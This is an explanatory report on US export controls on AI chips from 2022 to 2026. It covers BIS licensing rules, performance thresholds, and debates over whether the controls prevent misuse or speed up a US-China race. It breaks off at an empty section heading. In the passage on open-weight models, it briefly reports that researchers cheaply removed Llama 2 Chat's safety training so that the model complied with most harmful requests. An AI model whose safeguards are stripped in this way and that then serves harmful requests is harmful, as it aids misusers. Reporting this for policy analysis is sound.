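# US export controls on AI chips: preventing misuse or speeding up a race with China

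## AI chips and how the United States controls their export

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain processors, or servers that contain them, to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022, mainly to target China, and has revised them every year since. The original concern was China's military modernisation and surveillance, as the bureau restated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Supporters also defend the controls as a way to keep dangerous AI capabilities from rivals and from people who would misuse them. Critics think the controls speed up a race between the United States and China, and make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety.

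### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these are simple multiplications and additions, and the chip is fast because it does very many of them at once. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company began in 1993 with graphics chips for computer games and turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its products to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs.

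The two Nvidia chips that matter most for the policy are the H100, released in 2022, and the H200, released in 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. Both chips have the same processor, but the H100 has five stacks of fast memory, while the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H200's rated calculation speed is therefore no higher, but it can move data to and from memory more quickly.

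Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, they pass huge quantities of data through it and gradually adjust its weights (the numbers that make up the model), using thousands of chips together for weeks or months. To run a finished model, which engineers call inference, they keep the weights fixed and use them to answer requests. One request takes very little computing power, but a service with millions of users needs a great deal in total. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, Chris McGuire writes that training requires both fast calculation and fast memory. For inference, memory speed is often more important than calculation speed.

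The same chips can train AI models and run them, so a limit on chips affects both how large a model a country's developers can train and how many people they can serve with it. The computing power available for training or running models is called compute. McGuire estimates that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months.

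### Why supply passes through few hands

Nvidia designs its chips and relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC's most advanced factories have few competitors. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced production lines use. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

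A shortage of manufacturing capacity, memory or advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) holds up the rest of production. ABC News reports that suppliers of all three have struggled to keep up with demand, even from American buyers.

US controls bar Chinese firms, including Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. American and allied limits on equipment sales have also kept China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, at an older generation of production technology. Nvidia's last chip of that generation dates from 2020. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but, for lack of high-bandwidth memory, could turn only 200,000 to 300,000 of them into working chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected his company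 to make four to five million chips that year. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, but all those McGuire lists are far below Nvidia's.

### How a licence decision works

A company that wants to export AI chips first classifies them. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and a chip's performance determines whether it falls under 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips. Servers that contain these chips have their own code, 4A090, so that companies can't avoid the control by shipping the chips inside a server.

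The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS treats Macau in much the same way. The exporter must also find out who the buyer is and how they will use the chips. BIS publishes a blacklist of companies, the Entity List, and restricts some uses, such as supercomputers in embargoed countries, regardless of the buyer.

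If any of these checks shows that a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter files an application, which BIS reviews with other government agencies. The outcome depends heavily on BIS's policy for that type of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges the application on stated conditions, without leaning towards refusal. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the embargoed countries who needed a licence.

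Until January 2026, applications to sell the H200 in China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved them to case-by-case review, on conditions that the exporter must certify. Among the conditions, sales to China must not delay any American customer's order, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's US shipments, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before the chips are exported. An exporter who meets every condition can still be refused. Even so, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

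### Chips made abroad, and buyers with a parent in China

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a control that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss much of the trade. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In a typical case described by the anonymous Compute Law Blog, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan using American design software, for a customer in China, needs a licence from BIS. Advanced chipmaking depends so much on American software and tools that the rule covers almost every AI chip.

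For AI chips, the rule at first covered only goods bound for China, but it now applies to all destinations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope even when it removed most of the AI diffusion rule, a global licensing scheme of January 2025 that it never enforced. Whether a sale needs a licence still depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

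The rule also depends on manufacturers knowing who their customers are. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, when the prohibition was already in force. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for chip factories and packaging companies.

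If licences depended only on where chips were delivered, a Chinese company could avoid the requirement by taking delivery through a subsidiary in another country. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer operates. After BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it had never lapsed, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

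The headquarters test can produce odd results. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company that orders H200s from the United States gets case-by-case review if the chips are for a data centre in China, but faces a presumption of denial if they are for a subsidiary in Europe. A dealer in a third country who wants to send H200s on to China also faces a presumption of denial.

### Total processing performance

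Since 2023, BIS has decided which chips to control using total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that works across chip designs. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' specifications.

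The bit length is there because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. By Nvidia's specifications the standard server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

On 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles to about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Nvidia also lists speeds twice as high in its data sheets, but these rely on skipping zeros in the data, and BIS does not count them. The H200 has the same processor and therefore the same TPP, about 15,800.

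A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China. The threshold drops to 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon, such as the H100 and H200. That is why IFP puts both at almost ten times the threshold, although they are only a little over three times 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was 10% too fast, so the company released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*. The January 2026 policy for China set a much higher ceiling, a TPP of 21,000, and both the H100 and the H200 are below it.

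TPP is also the unit for limits on whole countries and data centres, where the numbers become hard to picture. Dividing by 15,800 turns them into H100s. The diffusion rule would have given each country in its middle tier, which took in most of the world, a quota; Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* outlines the system. The quota was about 790 million TPP:

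790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The rule of November 2026 on remote access (the use of chips through a rented cloud service) requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau, as Morrison Foerster explain:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The largest data centre operating in late 2025, American company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s by McGuire's figures. The country quota would have supplied a little under a fifth of that. The data-centre threshold is less than 0.3% of it, so it covers cloud contracts far smaller than the largest training clusters.

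These conversions have limited accuracy because TPP measures a chip's theoretical top speed and leaves out memory, software and reliability. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, but researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance in practice. BIS partly accounts for this gap in its January 2026 policy, which sets a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second in addition to its TPP limit.

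### Main decisions and events, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), its first rule on AI chips for China, which also expanded earlier controls on chipmaking equipment.
- 25 October 2023: BIS published new performance thresholds and the headquarters test, in force from 17 November.
- 2 October 2024: BIS opened a pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.
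- 5 December 2024: BIS published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024); controls on high-bandwidth memory began the same month.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI diffusion rule, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
- 16 January 2025: BIS published the extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies.
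- April 2025: The Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- May 2025: President Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- July 2025: The administration told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales to China after all.
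- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China.
- 31 May 2026: BIS (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied.
- July 2026: The US government cleared the Chinese telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, after Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*.
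- 19 November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, with new licence requirements for data centres and for five more countries, and the formal end of the diffusion rule.
- 3 December 2026: Huang answered questions from the Senate Banking Committee about the smuggling of chips into China.

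## How chip limits could prevent misuse or speed up a race

Supporters and critics of the controls agree that they make AI chips harder for some buyers to get, but disagree about the consequences. Supporters expect buyers who can't get the chips to fall behind or never reach the most dangerous capabilities. Critics expect the Chinese government to feel threatened, fund its own chip production and stop trusting Washington on safety. Some critics also worry about the countries and companies that still have access to the chips. Each view depends on several premises, some of which hold only for certain kinds of actors.

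### Preventing misuse by limiting compute

Misuse means deliberate harmful use of AI, such as a cyberattack or the design of a weapon. The argument that chip limits prevent it has four premises:

1. Creating a dangerous AI capability takes a great deal of compute.
2. Governments can count AI chips and withhold them.
3. Export licences keep the chips from those who would do harm with them.
4. Those actors have no other way to get the capability.

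*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a detailed case for using compute as a point of control. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can easily copy it, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. Large training runs also need buildings that are hard to hide. By one estimate the paper cites, the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.

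They also estimate what a leading model cost to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They assume that an H100 reaches 30% of its rated 990 trillion operations per second in practice and rents for $5.60 an hour:

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 19 million chip-hours

19 million × $5.60 ≈ $105 million

Only large companies and governments can spend that much on one model, but specialised models can be far cheaper. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which would cost about half a million dollars at the same prices. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, allowed for this. It required developers to report most models above 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. A model that helped someone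 design a pathogen might need no more chips than an ordinary research group can rent, so the first premise is weak for one of the most feared kinds of misuse.

The premise about licences is weak for a different reason: BIS can judge a buyer before a sale, but it can't monitor how the chips are used afterwards. Sastry and colleagues point out that this is why the controls target whole countries and organisations, and why they also block harmless research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what the controls need to work: checks on buyers after the sale, a way to detect diversion (the passing of chips to an unlicensed buyer or country), and a way to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, has called them the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime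 for AI chips, but they lack the nuclear regime's inspections.

### Rivals and misusers

Whether an actor can get around chip limits depends on what it wants to do. A rival state that wants its own leading models needs thousands of chips for months, and more for the next generation. It also needs chips to run the models for its army, companies and citizens. If it can't buy the best chips, it can smuggle them, rent them abroad, use larger numbers of weaker chips, make its own, or look for algorithms that need less compute. By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues already pointed to smuggling, cloud rental and the use of uncontrolled chips in response to the US rules.

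All of these options take time or money, and none removes the need for compute. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is the key factor, and that a country can make up for worse chips with more of them, but only to a point. The controls can therefore hold a rival state back somewhat, even if some chips get past them.

A small group that wants help with a cyberattack doesn't have to train a model. It can pay for access to one that someone else runs, or download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone. A single copy runs on a modest amount of hardware, which no export licence covers. A company that sells access to its model can refuse dangerous requests and close the group's account, but nobody can do this once the group has downloaded the weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 Chat in 2023 after investing in safety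 training, and researchers then removed that training with one chip and $200. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

For this group the fourth premise is false. Chip controls don't stop the group directly, but they could still affect it through the developers whose models it downloads. If the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the controls slow those companies, each new capability reaches the public later. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), a formal model of when it helps to keep weights private, notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, are already public.

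The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls but also supports open-weight models, and these aims conflict. An American company that publishes a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone the controls were supposed to exclude. A thief who copies the weights from the company's servers gives those capabilities to one buyer.

Some actors fall between the two cases. North Korea probably couldn't train a leading model even if Nvidia were free to sell to it, but it could steal or download one. For such a state, how well American labs protect their models and whether Chinese labs release theirs probably matter more than export licences.

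### How long a limit lasts

Even against a rival state, a chip limit delays a capability more than it prevents it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer's money buys a number of operations, and those operations produce a level of performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ stands for the price of hardware, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, and fₐ for the efficiency of algorithms, which determines how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

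Greater compute efficiency has two effects. Developers with little money can reach a level of capability that only the richest could reach before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The richest developers can also do more with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Existing capabilities therefore spread to more developers while the leaders develop new ones.

Their figures give a rough idea of how long a limit might last. Suppose the controls leave a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs for some capability. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. A tenfold gap takes about 3.3 halvings to close:

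3.3 × 9 months ≈ 30 months

If the developer could also buy better hardware at the usual pace, with computing power per dollar doubling every two years, the wait would fall to about 22 months. A smaller gap also means a shorter wait, such as nine months for a developer with half the compute it needs. Language models may improve faster or slower than image classifiers did, and a rival could shorten the wait by stealing weights or finding more chips.

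The controls look more durable as a way to keep a rival behind the leader than as a way to deny it any particular capability. Sastry and colleagues note that training a model at GPT-4's level gets cheaper each year, while training a frontier model gets more expensive. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, a country with few chips can reach last year's level without reaching this year's. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, because smaller developers then catch up.

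How much a delay helps prevent misuse depends on what defenders do with it. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious actors obtain it. In that time, companies can use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them, and governments can require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Delay helps less in some fields. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one, so 30 months of delay could leave defenders little better prepared.

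### Three routes to a faster race

Critics fear that chip controls could speed up a race, with each side developing AI faster or taking less care over safety because it is afraid the other will win. They describe three ways this could happen.

Chip controls could speed up a race most directly by making each side feel more threatened. Chinese leaders may read the controls as an attempt to hold their country down and respond with more spending or with pressure of their own. American officials then see that response as proof of hostility and tighten the rules again. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also warns of conflict over Taiwan. He blames the belief in Washington that whoever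 first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, wins everything. A crisis over Taiwan would also threaten the chip supply that the controls are meant to protect.

This is good evidence that controls can lead to retaliation, but weaker evidence about their effect on safety. A government can restrict exports in return, or subsidise its industry, without any laboratory testing its models less carefully. The race argument depends on laboratories testing less carefully, or at least on development actually speeding up.

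The second route is a push to build domestic chips, because denying chips to Chinese companies gives them a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Sastry and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, but they warn that, if it worked, it would leave two separate supply chains and less ability to govern AI through compute. The controls depend on governments being able to withhold chips, and they would then have undermined that ability. Distrust can add to the pressure. When Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspicions about its chips, which the company denied, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected in a commentary that procurement bans and a harder push for self-sufficiency would follow.

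Nvidia and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, have used this argument against strict controls. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. One reply is that China already had a reason, since Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Another is that wanting a chip industry isn't enough to create one, and McGuire's figures for Huawei's output are far below Nvidia's. Critics also say that lost sales will leave Western chip companies with less to spend on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites evidence against this, at least in the early years, from a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The paper also cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress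 by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently.

In a simulation for *GPS-Bench* (2026), researchers had language models play 13 actors affected by the 2022 controls, including both governments, Nvidia, Chinese laboratories, TSMC and the European Union. Most of the simulated companies on both sides wanted to adjust the controls, but the simulated Chinese government preferred to keep them because they justified its campaign for self-reliance. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members, and put their money into two rival sets of factories and funds. This closely fits the critics' prediction, but the models were trained after 2022 and had probably read a good deal about what the real governments did, so the result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

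The third route is lost trust. Governments must share information about dangerous capabilities and accidents to cooperate on AI safety, and they will share less if each suspects the other of trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing makes joint safety research harder and promotes secrecy, which also weakens public debate about the risks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

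That complaint was about the plan's language, and the chip rules had been in force for almost three years by then. Export controls, hostile speeches and the general decline in relations happened at the same time, so it is hard to say how much distrust each caused.

### A model of leads and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that combines both sides of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

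A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be careful only up to the point where the second team would gain by overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.8, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.05 to it. If it stays behind, there is a 25% chance that the leader succeeds, and it values that success at 0.2. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the second team has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, overtaking would pay. This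 gives a simple rule:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Export controls can change both numbers. The values below are invented, but they show how the arguments interact.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The controls double the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| They also raise enmity to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
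| The rival then closes most of the gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Supporters have the second row in mind, and critics have the last. The third row is a partial success because the leader is still safer than it was at the start, even though the controls have made relations worse. In general, the controls help if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If enmity rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, the lead has to grow by more than a quarter, from 0.2 to above 0.25. If chip limits only delay a rival, the extra lead eventually disappears, but the enmity may remain.

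The model's most important assumption is that the leader spends its whole lead on safety. A team in the model gains nothing from winning earlier or by a larger margin, so it uses any spare lead for precautions. A real company might instead use its lead to release a stronger product, and a government might use it to build weapons. If the leader in the second row spent only half of its lead on precautions, its safety level would be 0.25, the same as before the controls.

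Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument of this kind in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to compete hard, partly because it could later "cash in" some of its lead for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires an American government that considers safety important, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent AI would have the right aims. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built one.

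Some results of the model favour supporters of the controls. In one case, enmity is 1, the teams know each other's capabilities, and cutting corners can make up for any difference in skill (the highest possible capability is 0.5). The average chance of disaster is then about 92% with five teams and 83% with two, so a control that removed serious competitors would reduce the danger. But if the two remaining teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the figure would fall to 75%. This complicates the case for counting chips, because each side could use the count to see how close the other is. Sastry and colleagues see this visibility as an advantage, since governments need it to negotiate agreements and check that others keep them. Armstrong and colleagues accept that agreements could take teams out of the race, and recommend joint projects and shared discoveries to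 reduce enmity.

The model does not represent chips, only a lead that may or may not come from them. It also leaves out war and anything that misusers might do with the winner's technology.

### Whether there is a race to speed up

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat a race as a serious danger but still support controls. They want rival states to deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. To prevent misuse, they want all of these states to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their proposal covers model weights as well as chips, so it at least addresses the risk that a small group steals a model. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three compare a future race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might accept a double-digit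 risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Schmidt and Wang have also argued for competing with China. Schmidt chaired the national commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War", according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether sabotage by cyberattack could stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that seems harmless.

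Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, rejects the premise that China is in this race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story is dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. His co-author's article in Transformer gives some of the evidence. China's main plan for using AI across the economy doesn't mention AGI, its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for such a project. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while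 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The case for the controls doesn't depend on a race to AGI. BIS originally justified them by China's military modernisation and surveillance, which could benefit from AI well short of superintelligence. The evidence that China isn't racing may also be partly a result of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on more compute. If so, a supporter could say that China isn't racing because the controls are working. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

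Neither reply shows what would happen if the restrictions were tighter or looser. Controls based on the view that AI is a decisive weapon might persuade Chinese leaders to adopt that view, if they now see AI as an ordinary economic technology like electricity. But if they already want to build AGI and lack only the chips, the controls hold them back.

Other critics doubt that anyone can win the race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare, add that competitors rapidly copy what they learn about AI from each other. If these critics are right, a lead is worth less than both sides think, and so is a policy that secures one. But two governments that wrongly believe a decisive advantage is possible can still cut corners to get it.

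### The concentration of compute

The last argument concerns the actors who keep their chips. It assumes that compute is becoming a major source of economic and political power, that export controls give a few actors more compute or more authority over it, and that nobody will be able to stop those actors from abusing it.

The claim about power has reasonable support. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the developers who spend most on compute discover new capabilities first, and they can make an early lead last by building AI into products that customers find hard to leave. The effect of export controls is harder to isolate, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML already dominated their markets before 2022 and the controls took advantage of that dominance. The controls also let a government decide who may buy. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to capture this kind of power for their own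 benefit, and that centralised control has often helped governments suppress dissent. In 2024, they thought control over computing was still fairly widely spread, and they saw no sign that the main suppliers were using their position for political ends.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces how the US government has since extended export law from chips to model weights and then to access to finished models. In June 2026, the government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off from AI services as well as hardware. This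 gave governments outside the US and China a reason to want their own AI systems, and Rhodium Group expects them to try to build them.

Concentration could also be dangerous inside the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might protect itself from foreign dictators but still come under a dictator at home.

Spreading compute more widely also has risks, which is a problem for critics of the controls. It gives more actors the means to create dangerous capabilities, and in Armstrong's model it usually adds teams to the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compromise called the Secure Chips Agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would get access to the best chips in return for verifiable assurances about safety. According to the paper, importers such as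 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, and China might see the agreement as another hostile act, although it would offer China a way to regain access. The agreement would also work only while the best chips stay scarce, because a country that could buy equally good ones from Huawei would have little reason to let inspectors in.

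## The first controls on China, 2022 to 2024

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted chip sales to China one buyer at a time. Officials put organisations with military ties on the Entity List, and other Chinese companies could keep buying. In 2015, for example, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the 2022 controls, that the university bought the banned chips through shell companies and still used them in its newer supercomputers.

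### From denying uses to keeping a lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a broader aim three weeks before the new rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that year's restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield.

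A policy of denying chips to an army only needs to restrict sales to a hospital or a video-game company if the chips would end up with the army. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives a reason to restrict any sale, because any progress by a Chinese company reduces the lead, whatever the company uses its chips for.

BIS justified the October rule by pointing to particular uses of the technology, rather than by using Sullivan's argument. It said China was using supercomputers and AI to speed up military planning, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using AI to monitor its own citizens. As an example, BIS cited two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which it believed China used in work on nuclear explosives. Its case for the rule was entirely about the Chinese state, not the small groups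 of misusers who feature in many arguments about AI safety.

Even so, BIS applied the rule to the whole country. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins commercial technology to the armed forces, made it hard to know which products would reach the military. Allen thought the Biden administration had given up trying to separate the two markets. Even an American company with a data centre in China would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial. He also expected officials to keep the performance limit fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that the gap would widen every year. A rule justified by military uses could therefore also produce the growing lead that Sullivan wanted, so the two sides could argue for years about its real purpose.

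### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The rule took effect in three stages between 7 and 21 October. For chips, BIS set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- Its computing power, on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip before the H100, was only just over the TPP limit, at about 4,990, and exactly at the link-speed limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly exchange results during training. Allen explains that the link-speed limit was meant to single out data-centre chips and leave China free to buy powerful processors for individual machines, such as game consoles.

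BIS also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to factories in China that could make logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory chips at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. It would normally deny licences for Chinese-owned factories, but could review applications case by case for factories owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries. This mattered most to South Korea, whose companies had invested heavily in Chinese plants.

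A third set of restrictions required "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment they worked on was not American. A member of the public later told BIS that engineers might give up their citizenship to keep such jobs, with the Chinese government paying for a new passport. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and had no authority over immigration.

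Allen counted four "chokeholds" in the policy, which limited China's access to AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts for building those machines. BIS also tightened existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii. Allen wrote that Washington had previously aimed to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind, but with these measures was trying to push it below the level it had already reached.

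### The A800 and H800

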